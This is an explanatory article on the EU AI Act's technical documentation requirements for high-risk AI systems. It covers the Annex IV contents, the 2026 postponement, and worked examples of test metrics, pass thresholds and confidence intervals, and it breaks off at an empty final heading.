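# Technical documentation for high-risk AI systems in the EU, and whether test thresholds must be set in advance

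## What are high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models, and when do the EU rules apply?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Its rules for high-risk AI systems require the maker to compile technical documentation, a file that shows authorities how the system works, how the maker tested it and why it meets the law. Makers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, must keep a separate record. Both records rely heavily on test results. If a program finds 84% of the tumours in a set of scans, whether it passes depends on the threshold someone chose, so a reader of the file will want to know who chose it and whether they did so before seeing the result.

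The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, whereas most regulators elsewhere had issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU that sell there, or whose systems produce output that people in the EU use. The Act doesn't cover military, defence and national security systems, or systems built only for scientific research.

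The Act classifies AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal only if they meet detailed requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure requirements. The Act sets no product requirements for other systems. When the Commission proposed the Act, it expected these to make up 85% of AI systems, a figure it repeats in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

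### Two routes to high-risk status

One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists eight areas where AI can do particular damage to people's safety or rights and names specific uses under each. Recruitment is listed, so software that sorts CVs for an employer is a high-risk system. The law covers this software because it can decide who gets an interview, even though it isn't physically dangerous.

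According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A provider that relies on this exemption must write down its reasoning before the sale and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a program that scores applicants on their personal data usually does.

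The other route to high-risk status is through Annex I, a list of older EU laws on the safety of particular products, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an assessment by an outside body. One clear example is an AI component that keeps a surgical robot from injuring the patient. Convenience features do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger someone. Machinery used to be another standard example, but a 2026 amendment moved it to a separate part of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery law.

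The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* start from a system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A text-ranking program is high-risk if a company markets it for shortlisting job applicants, but not if the company markets it for sorting invoices. The Commission was due to publish guidance on borderline cases by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* came late, as a draft open for comments until 23 July 2026.

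### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

A model is a component that becomes an AI system when someone adds the other parts that make it usable, such as an interface. For example, a large language model, which produces text in response to text, becomes part of a recruitment system when someone adds a screen for recruiters, a set of instructions and access to a firm's job applications. High-risk status applies to systems and depends on their use. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later builds with it, because it can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Providers of the most capable of these models have extra duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that is specific to those models.

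Both sets of rules apply when one company builds a high-risk system on another company's general-purpose model. The recruitment firm is responsible for the system but may know little about how the other company trained or tested the model. The Act therefore requires a written agreement between them that specifies the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply.

Article 3 defines the provider as whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up text of the whole Act). In the recruitment example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The provider must compile the technical documentation.

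Three kinds of body check compliance. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale; many already do this for medical devices. A market surveillance authority is a national authority that checks systems already on the market and can order corrections. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

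Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also had sole charge of many AI systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same provider or another company in its group. For example, it supervises a CV-sorting tool sold by the developer of the underlying language model, while a national authority supervises a similar tool sold by a start-up that licenses the model. There are exceptions, including systems in Annex I products. Since the same date, the AI Office has also had sole charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

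### How a provider proves that a system meets the law

The Act follows the pattern of EU product law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and medical devices. It sets essential requirements in general terms, which for high-risk AI cover areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Technical standards then supply the detail that engineers can work to.

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Providers don't have to use one, but a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Providers who don't follow the standard must show for themselves that their system meets those requirements.

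A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements, before it goes on sale. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment alone, and no outsider need see the technical documentation before the sale. This procedure is called internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system complies, and verifies that its design and development process matches that documentation.

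Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception within Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, their provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise a notified body must assess both the quality management system and the technical documentation. For Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added to it. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards. If the product includes AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

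A system that changes substantially after its assessment must be assessed again. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them at the first assessment and recorded them in the documentation.

For most Annex III systems, the provider itself designs and runs the test, decides whether the result is good enough, and declares that the system complies with the law. A market surveillance authority may later review the documentation, which is its main evidence of how the provider reached that judgement.

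### When the rules apply

The Annex III rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. A week before that date, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI".

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
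| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Published accounts differ on when the EU adopted the amendment. The European Parliament briefing gives 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, which is authoritative, records the Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. The amendment was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

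The legislators explained in the amendment's preamble that the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. They reasoned that compliance would cost far more than expected without these, and that keeping the date did not justify the extra cost. In May 2023 the Commission had asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the bodies missed that too. By October 2026 one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development.

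In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time, since the demands on high-risk systems, which Raposo considers excessive, remain. Even if the demands are reasonable, the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready. If the standards are delayed again, providers will face general requirements without the detail that was supposed to make them workable.

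The Act does not apply to a high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules for it start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption to a type and model, not to each individual copy. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its CV-sorting software in November 2027, it may keep selling the same version afterwards without a conformity assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

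The duties for general-purpose models are already law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, so a company that released a new model that autumn had to have its documentation ready. Companies selling recruitment software had at least another year to prepare theirs.

### Metrics and thresholds: an example

Suppose a provider of CV-sorting software tests it on ten past applications. Experienced recruiters have already judged five of the applicants qualified and five unqualified. The software scores each application from 0 to 1 and puts forward every applicant who reaches a set score.

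| Applicant | Score | Qualified? | Put forward at 0.70? | Put forward at 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 0.80 | no | yes | yes |
| D | 0.75 | yes | yes | yes |
| E | 0.60 | yes | no | yes |
| F | 0.55 | no | no | yes |
| G | 0.45 | yes | no | no |
| H | 0.30 | no | no | no |
| I | 0.20 | no | no | no |
| J | 0.10 | no | no | no |

The decision threshold is a product setting that determines the score an applicant needs for the software to put them forward. At 0.70, the software puts forward four people, three of them qualified. At 0.50, it puts forward six, four of them qualified.

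A metric is a defined quantity that a test measures. One possible metric here is the detection rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the software finds. It is 60% (3 out of 5) at a decision threshold of 0.70 and 80% (4 out of 5) at 0.50. Another is accuracy, the share of all ten applicants whom the software classifies correctly. The software makes three mistakes at each threshold, so its accuracy is 70% at both. Judged by accuracy alone, the two versions are equally good, although the software rejects two qualified applicants at 0.70 and only one at 0.50.

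The acceptance threshold, or pass mark, is the value that the metric must reach for the system to pass the test. Changing it does not change the software. If the provider requires a detection rate of at least 80%, the software fails at a decision threshold of 0.70 and passes at 0.50. A provider whose software fails could lower the decision threshold, which changes the software and lets more unqualified people through. It could also leave the software unchanged and lower the acceptance threshold to 60%, or switch the metric to accuracy and count 70% as a pass. A provider would commit to these choices in a test plan, which states what will be tested, on what data, by which metrics and with what rule for passing.

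Article 3 of the Act does not define any of these three terms. It defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, without specifying a number. It also separates validation data, which a developer uses to tune a system, from testing data, which are used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. Choosing a decision threshold is tuning, so a provider who chooses 0.50 because it gives the best result on these ten applications has used its testing data as validation data, and needs new cases to find out how well the software works. It would also need many more than ten, because with only five qualified applicants in the set, each one changes the detection rate by twenty percentage points.

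## What must the technical documentation of a high-risk system contain?

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date afterwards. Test results are only one part of this documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess this, in a clear and comprehensive form.

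Besides the system's strengths, an authority needs to know which assumptions the developers made, what trade-offs they accepted and which people the system works badly for. According to the Act's preamble, authorities must also be able to trace how a provider developed a system and follow how it performs throughout its life. Annex IV lists the minimum contents in nine points, which apply only as far as they are relevant to the system, so the documentation for pure software needs no photographs, for example.

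The Act contains no sample documentation. A guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives one official indication of the expected detail. AESIA developed it in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies prepare AI systems under an authority's supervision. The guide isn't binding, and it predates the 2026 amendment. It uses two example systems, one that helps employers decide whom to promote and one that handles applications for public aid.

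The provider of the promotion system, a start-up, keeps its documentation in a wiki that records every version of every page and who is responsible for it. The provider of the aid system keeps a master document that points to a folder for each part of the file. Its AI developers write the part on development, and its risk department the part on unwanted outcomes. AESIA advises providers to plan all this from the design stage. That is sensible, because a team that writes the file just before launch has to explain its early choices from memory.

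### The nine points of Annex IV

Point 1 is a general description of the system. The provider states the system's intended purpose, the provider's name, and the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones. The provider also describes the other hardware and software that the system works with, the forms in which it is sold (such as a download or an online service) and the machines that can run it. The description also covers the deployer's interface and the instructions for use. If the system is part of a physical product, the provider adds pictures of the product's exterior, markings and internal layout. The text on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page requires the description of the interface twice, under 1(g) and 1(h), which looks like a drafting error.

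An authority needs this information to identify the system it is examining. The intended purpose determines whether the system is high-risk, and documentation for version 3 is of little help in investigating a complaint about version 4. AESIA therefore expects a list of every software library and outside component, with its version and the date when the provider added it. Its guide goes further than the law in places; for example, Annex IV requires only the provider's name, but the guide adds the roles and qualifications of the people who built the system.

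Point 2, on how the provider built the system, is the longest. It covers the development method, including any ready-made models or tools from other companies and what the provider did with them. It also covers the system's general logic, what it optimises for, and the main design choices and assumptions, including those about the people the system will assess. AESIA's promotion system, for example, turns non-numerical information about employees into values by looking for positive words such as "good" and "efficient". The provider has to record this as an assumption. An inspector needs that record to ask whether managers use those words equally often about men and women, because the scores alone don't show which words the system looks for.

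The provider must also explain any trade-offs it made in meeting the Act's requirements. The provider of AESIA's aid system accepts slightly more false positives (awards to families that do not qualify) to avoid wrongly refusing families that are entitled to help. According to the guide, the file should state what the provider traded against what, why it had to choose, how the solution works and how it affects the system's purpose. The adjustment makes wrongful refusals rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the guide overstates its effect by describing it as excluding that risk.

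The rest of point 2 covers the software architecture and computing resources; the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data; the human oversight the system needs; changes the provider has planned; and cybersecurity. For each data set, AESIA expects a sheet that explains even the column headings, since "AGE" could mean a patient's present age or the age at which the patient fell ill. A provider that deletes outliers should give its reasons and include a sample of the deleted data. This information is useful to authorities because a fault in a trained system often originates in data they could not otherwise see.

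A provider that builds on another company's model may not have this information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff to turn Annex IV and Articles 9 to 15 into questions for the provider of a recruitment tool. Their example tool uses another company's general-purpose model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. They conclude that the tool's provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, before and after the sale. They worked from a single scenario and leave measurement to future research, so the paper identifies where the gaps arise but not how common they are.

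The Act's main remedy is the written agreement between the two companies. The 2026 amendment also strengthened the rules for a company that turns someone else's ordinary system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general text-ranking program for shortlisting job applicants, for example, becomes the provider and has to produce the file. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, under the new Article 25 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one.

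Under point 3, the provider describes what the system can and cannot do in use, what harm it could foreseeably cause, how people should oversee it and what input data it needs. AESIA expects the aid system's provider to foresee, for example, that the system may refuse an eligible family whose details are incomplete or fall outside the range of its training data. The guide also recommends a leaflet for the people who oversee the system, covering its capabilities, limits, appropriate uses and foreseeable misuses. The documentation itself should give examples of the system failing and explain how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question. If the system later causes harm, an authority can compare that harm with what the provider foresaw and judge whether the people overseeing the system had a realistic chance of stopping it.

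The provider documents test evidence under three points. Point 2(g) covers test procedures, metrics and signed reports. Point 3 includes the expected accuracy. In point 4, the provider explains why its metrics suit the system.

Point 5 is a detailed description of the risk management system, the continuous process under Article 9 by which the provider identifies and reduces risks. AESIA wants the provider to attach the resulting report and the documentation of each protective measure. An authority can then check whether every risk in point 3 has a matching measure.

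Point 6 is a history of relevant changes. In one of AESIA's examples, two large customers of the promotion system, an insurer and a bank, ask for faster analysis. The provider switches to software libraries that run calculations in parallel, adapts the architecture and adds the processing time for each employee to the interface. It then records in an update sheet the date, the new version number, the customers' comments, the technical changes and the parts of the file that it revised (the list of libraries, the instructions for use, the component diagram and the test procedures). The guide places this example under the planned changes in point 2(f), but it fits point 6 better because the request came from customers already using the system.

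With such a history, an authority can establish which version was running when an incident happened. It can also see whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial change, which would require a new conformity assessment.

Under point 7, the provider lists the harmonised standards it applied. A provider that applied none must describe in detail how it met the requirements and list any other standards or specifications it used. From this, the authority can see where it must presume compliance and where the provider must prove it. For most of the requirements, providers preparing a file in late 2026 had to plan for the detailed description, because the only harmonised standard available covered quality management.

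Point 8 is a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that the system complies. The provider can issue the declaration only after the conformity assessment, which relies on the technical documentation, so the copy is added once the rest of the documentation is complete.

Finally, point 9 covers how the provider will evaluate the system's performance once it is on the market, including the post-market monitoring plan. An authority needs the plan because a system that worked well in testing may do worse with different users or newer data. The Commission was originally supposed to impose a template for the plan, but the European Union dropped that requirement in the 2026 amendment, partly to let providers tailor their monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before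 the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

### Documents that surround the file

Several other records overlap with the technical documentation, and providers can easily confuse them.

| Record | Content | Relation to the technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Guidance for the deployer on the system's purpose, limits and oversight | Included in the file and also supplied to the deployer |
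| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Events that the system records while it runs | Separate from the file |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | The provider's policies and procedures for complying with the Act | Separate from the file, with its own documentation |
| Declaration of conformity (Article 47) | The provider's signed statement that the system complies | A document in its own right, with a copy in the file |

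An employer that buys CV-sorting software receives the instructions, but Article 11 gives it no right to see the rest of the technical documentation, which the provider writes for authorities and notified bodies. The instructions therefore have to include whatever the employer needs to use the software properly, such as how to interpret a score and when to overrule it.

The test logs that Annex IV requires record what happened when the provider tested the system before sale. The automatic logs under Article 12 start when the system goes into use, and authorities can consult them to reconstruct a particular incident. Providers must keep the automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, and the technical documentation for ten years.

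A company can use one quality management system for all its high-risk systems, but each system needs its own technical documentation. For example, the quality management system's procedures may require a named manager to approve training data, while the technical documentation for the CV-sorting software describes the data that the manager approved.

### What the quality management standard covers

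CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286:2026 as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The standard sets requirements for the quality management systems of providers in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Providers that follow it have since been presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

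The standard mainly covers Article 17, but it overlaps with Article 11 because a quality management system must also govern how a company produces and controls its documents. The October 2025 draft, previewed on CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) page, has a clause of about two pages on documented information and another of less than a page on product documentation. These clauses fit Article 11's procedural requirements to prepare the file before the sale and keep it current, but they are too short to supply the technical content that Annex IV requires. Even an excellent procedure for documenting training data does not ensure that the data are good.

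A provider should therefore not treat EN 18286 as proof that its file is adequate. Annex ZA matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the Act, and that mapping limits what a provider can claim for Article 11. CEN-CENELEC describes the standard as part of a broader suite, and the detail on matters such as risk management has to come from the other standards in that suite.

A provider that has applied EN 18286 must still describe how it achieved accuracy and human oversight. Article 11 requires the technical documentation to demonstrate compliance with those requirements, and a standard on quality management cannot demonstrate it. Point 7 of Annex IV could be misread as exempting such a provider, because it requires a detailed description of the provider's own solutions where "no such harmonised standards have been applied", and EN 18286 is a harmonised standard.

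### Regulated products and smaller firms

EU medical device law already requires the manufacturer of a surgical robot to keep technical documentation. If the robot contains a high-risk AI system, Article 11 of the AI Act requires a single set of documentation that covers both laws. The manufacturer doesn't have to describe the robot twice, but it must add everything in Annex IV that the medical file lacks. AESIA advises such manufacturers to extend their existing procedures and, where necessary, train the staff who run them.

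The 2026 amendment may reduce the AI documentation that some manufacturers have to add. Where the law on a product already offers equal or better protection, the Commission can limit specific duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 11, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and duties concerned. Until it does, manufacturers of these products cannot know exactly how much AI documentation they will need.

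Smaller firms may provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. The original Act gave this option to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff and stay within certain financial limits. The German AI association KIBV (2026) argued that companies that have just outgrown the SME definition face the same difficulties with compliance and raising capital. The amendment extended the option to these companies, known as small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff.

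To use the option, a firm must fill in a form that the Commission has to create. The Commission does not appear to have issued it by early December 2026, and Article 11 sets no deadline for it. A small firm that starts on its file before the form exists has to work from the full Annex IV. Even with the form, a firm will have to cover all nine points, because Article 11 simplifies only how it provides the information. AESIA also expects small companies to cover every part of the file, and suggests giving each part to whoever works on that subject.

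Article 11 requires notified bodies to accept the form. This helps a small maker of medical devices, but notified bodies play no part in most assessments of Annex III systems. Article 11 does not require market surveillance authorities to accept the form, so a start-up that sells recruitment software could use it correctly and still have to answer an authority's questions about its contents.

A separate concession will let small firms use a simpler quality management system. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on which elements they may simplify, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of the Commission's plans by EOC, a Cypriot organisation.

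### How long the provider keeps the file, and how the list can change

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The same period applies to the documentation of the quality management system, the declaration of conformity, and any decisions a notified body issued or changes it approved. Banks and other financial institutions keep the technical documentation with the records that financial services law already requires.

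A start-up and its software subscriptions may not last the ten years for which the documentation must be kept. The Act leaves each member state to decide how the documentation remains available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. In AESIA's example, the provider of the promotion system moves its wiki to more reliable servers, keeps a backup with a cloud service, and deposits the login details for the backup with a notary for ten years. Otherwise, an authority could find that the documents still exist but nobody left at the company can open them.

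The Commission can amend Annex IV when technical progress makes a change necessary for the file to keep providing all the information needed to assess compliance. It does this by delegated act, a legal measure it adopts itself under powers from the Parliament and the Council. AESIA infers that providers need a procedure to monitor the annex, because their duty to keep the file up to date could extend to new items.

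### Costs, fines and the complaint about paperwork

Reliable figures for the cost of technical documentation are hard to find. The European Union gave no sum when it cited higher compliance costs as a reason for the 2026 postponement. EU AI Act Docs' *Your chatbot is about to become a liability* puts consultants' fees at €15,000 to €50,000 for documents that the company's own tool generates for $197. The article is an advertisement, and the company gains from making the alternative look expensive. Even an accurate fee would leave out the time of the provider's engineers, who are often the only people able to explain the design choices and the data.

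Under Article 99 of the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a provider that breaches its obligations for a high-risk system faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €1 billion is therefore €30 million. For SMEs the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

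In 2026, the European Union added periodic penalties for companies whose systems the AI Office supervises. They can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day it refuses, for example, to answer a formal request for information or submit to an inspection.

Industry groups complain mainly about duplication. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) argues that overlapping EU digital laws make start-ups document and assess the same things more than once, which raises their costs and slows innovation. *AI Act Simplification* (2025), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, argues that vehicle approval rules already cover every relevant aspect of high-risk AI, so adding the AI Act's requirements to them would only create more paperwork. Cars belong to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, so Bitkom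 is objecting to what the EU might later write into vehicle law.

The European Union replies that the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them, because it covers risks they do not, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour by a model. It adds that manufacturers may build the AI checks into their existing risk and quality management systems. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to do this.

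For regulated products, this reply is reasonable but incomplete. A medical device's safety file won't necessarily explain how the manufacturer labelled its training data. But a single file removes duplication only if the manufacturer can tell which existing documents satisfy both laws, and guidance on this is still to come. The reply is weaker for a start-up that sells recruitment software, which usually has no earlier product file to build on. Most of its work is writing down its design choices, data and risks for the first time. The simplified form could make that quicker, but a start-up that didn't record those things while building the software will have to reconstruct them.

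## How do test results enter the documentation?

A start-up can sometimes work out afterwards why it chose a design, but a test result is much harder to reconstruct. A detection rate of 92% means little unless the provider knows which version of the system it tested, which data it used, and what it counted as a success. Annex IV therefore requires a record of how the test was done as well as its result.

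### The test record

Under point 2(g), the provider must describe its validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data used in them, and the metrics it uses to measure accuracy, robustness (how well the system copes with errors and unusual conditions) and compliance with the other legal requirements. The provider must also cover potentially discriminatory impacts. The file includes the test logs and, in the words of the European Commission's copy, "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

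A log is the raw output of a test run, such as a list of CVs with the score the software gave each one. A report is a person's account of the results. An authority that has both can recalculate the reported figure and knows whom to ask if it gets a different answer. Read literally, "all" includes reports of tests that the system failed, which matters if a provider tested several times before passing.

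For each test, AESIA expects at least the date, the versions of the test data and the system, the results and the signature. An authority can use these to tell whether a result belongs to the product on sale. The list doesn't include the pass mark, and the date of a report doesn't show when the provider chose the pass mark. Whether the Act requires the provider to choose it before testing is a separate question.

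AESIA also asks for evidence about the whole program, not just the model. Its list includes tests of individual pieces of code, of how the parts work together, and of the interface. For example, a CV-sorting model might rank applicants well in tests on clean text, but those tests would not reveal that the component that reads PDF files drops every second page.

The guide also calls for a history of changes to the data set. If 200 difficult CVs are dropped from the test data between two versions, the detection rate can rise even though the software is no better.

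The provider has to say which measure of discrimination it used, because there are several. One measure on AESIA's list, the difference in equal opportunities, compares how often the system finds the qualified people in each group. Another compares how often each group gets a favourable result, whether or not its members are qualified. A recruitment tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

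Point 3 of Annex IV covers how well the system is expected to perform in use, overall and for the specific groups of people it is meant for. AESIA would add the minimum acceptable values for accuracy and robustness, and the warnings the system gives if it cannot guarantee them. That goes beyond the wording of Annex IV, which mentions an expected level of accuracy but no minimum.

Point 4, on why the metrics suit the system, is a single line in the Act, but it calls for more judgement than the other points. The accuracy and robustness checklist on Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page separates items an assessor can tick off from items that depend on context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use.

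### A worked example

In an invented example, a provider sells a tool that screens job applications. Its test plan requires the tool to find at least 90% of qualified applicants, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must also be above 90%.

The interval is there because any test uses a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the test, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. The simplest formula, where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of people tested, is:

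*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The provider tests the tool on 1,000 past applicants whom recruiters had judged qualified, and the tool finds 920 of them, or 92%. The formula gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 90.3% to 93.7%, and the tool passes.

Of those 1,000 people, 100 were over 50, and the tool found 91 of them. A rate of 91% looks almost as good, but with only 100 people the margin of error grows to 5.6 points and the interval runs from 85.4% to 96.6%. Because that interval includes rates both below and above 90%, the provider has tested too few older applicants to show whether the tool passes or fails for them. If the observed rate stayed at 91%, the provider would need to test roughly 3,150 qualified older applicants to bring the lower end of the interval above 90%.

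| Part of Annex IV | What the provider records |
|---|---|
| 2(g), procedure and data | Version of the tool; 1,000 qualified applicants, 100 of them over 50; how the provider selected them and kept them out of training |
| 2(g), metric and results | Detection rate; 920 of 1,000 found (90.3% to 93.7%); 91 of 100 older applicants found (85.4% to 96.6%); logs and signed report |
| 3 | Expected detection rate of 92% overall and 91% for older applicants, with a warning that the second figure is uncertain |
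| 4 | Why the detection rate suits a screening tool, and which errors it misses |
| 2(f) | Changes the provider has already planned, and how it will test them |

Whether the tool passes depends on the rule as much as on the results. If the provider had required only an observed rate of 90%, the tool would have passed for both groups. If the rule about the interval applies to all applicants together, the tool passes and the doubt about older applicants is a note in the file. If it applies to each group separately, the provider has to do more testing before it can claim a pass.

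Even the choice of formula can determine whether the tool passes. Suppose it had found 918 of the 1,000. The simple formula gives a lower end of 90.1%, which is a pass, but the Wilson formula, a common alternative that is more reliable for small samples, gives 89.9%, a fail. If the plan specifies only a "95% confidence interval", the provider can pick whichever formula gives the better result.

Under point 4, the provider could argue that the detection rate suits the tool because the worst error is to reject a qualified person, who then loses the chance of an interview. But a tool that put everyone forward would find 100% of qualified applicants and be useless, so the provider needs a second metric, such as the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool puts forward.

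The documentation should also explain where the label "qualified" came from. If it came from recruiters who underrated older applicants, the data would list some good candidates as unqualified, and the test would count the tool as correct each time it rejected one.

Annex IV doesn't mention confidence intervals, so a provider could report 92% and 91% without them. AESIA does ask for them in the information for people who oversee the system. An authority that receives only the percentages can still calculate the intervals if the file includes the number of people in each group.

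### What the employer learns

The employer that buys the tool gets its figures from the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in them. The Commission's *Article 13* page requires the instructions to give the accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. If all 1,000 applicants in the example had applied for shop work, the instructions should warn that the 92% may not hold for engineers.

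Results for particular groups go into the instructions only "when appropriate". Point 3 of Annex IV has no such qualifier, although the whole annex applies only as far as it is relevant. The authority may therefore see the weak evidence on older applicants when the employer does not, even though the employer has to decide how far to trust the tool's rejections.

Leaving out differences in results between age groups would be hard to defend. *Recital 74* in the Act's preamble (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements. An employer that reads "finds 92% of qualified applicants" will probably assume the figure holds for applicants of any age.

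### When a correct figure hides a fault

Correct accuracy figures can conceal a serious problem. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes an example in the software behind RIOT, an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's facial expressions. Emotion recognition is on the Annex III list. The researchers assessed the software with a catalogue that works like a long questionnaire on six aspects of trustworthy AI, developed by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They covered two of these aspects, reliability and fairness.

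The original software was no longer maintained, so its model first had to be rebuilt from the published documentation. The model sorted faces into four emotions: anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right about 54% of the time, roughly twice as often as random guessing. Its performance was recorded mainly in tables showing which emotions it mistook for which.

Further tests showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, even when it was right. A model with no information would give each of the four emotions 25%, so this model was choosing its answers by tiny margins, which the accuracy figure did not show. The original image collection also did not record people's age, sex or race, so nobody could have calculated results for separate groups.

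The researchers then built a larger model and trained it on more images, including some altered to imitate poor lighting and head coverings. To compare groups, they used FairFace, software that estimates a person's age, sex and race from a photograph. The new model was 68.19% accurate, above the 60% minimum they had set, and its confidence rose to 78.7%. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men, but only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over.

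The last figure is far below the 60% minimum, which the researchers applied only to the overall result. They explain that they couldn't find more images of people over 70, who are not the installation's main audience, and that other uses would require a fix before certification. They still judged the gaps between groups acceptable in every category they tested, without specifying how large a gap would be unacceptable. A provider of a recruitment tool could hardly dismiss a gap of more than 20 points for older people this way.

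The study is convincing evidence that accuracy alone is not enough, but weaker evidence of how much the assessment improved the system. The researchers tested the old and new models on different collections of images, so part of the rise in accuracy from 54% to 68% may come from the images. They also assessed their own work, as most providers of Annex III systems will, and used software to guess the group labels. The rise in confidence to 78.7% isn't entirely good either. If that figure is an average over the test images, the new model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten percentage points.

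### Connecting results to legal requirements

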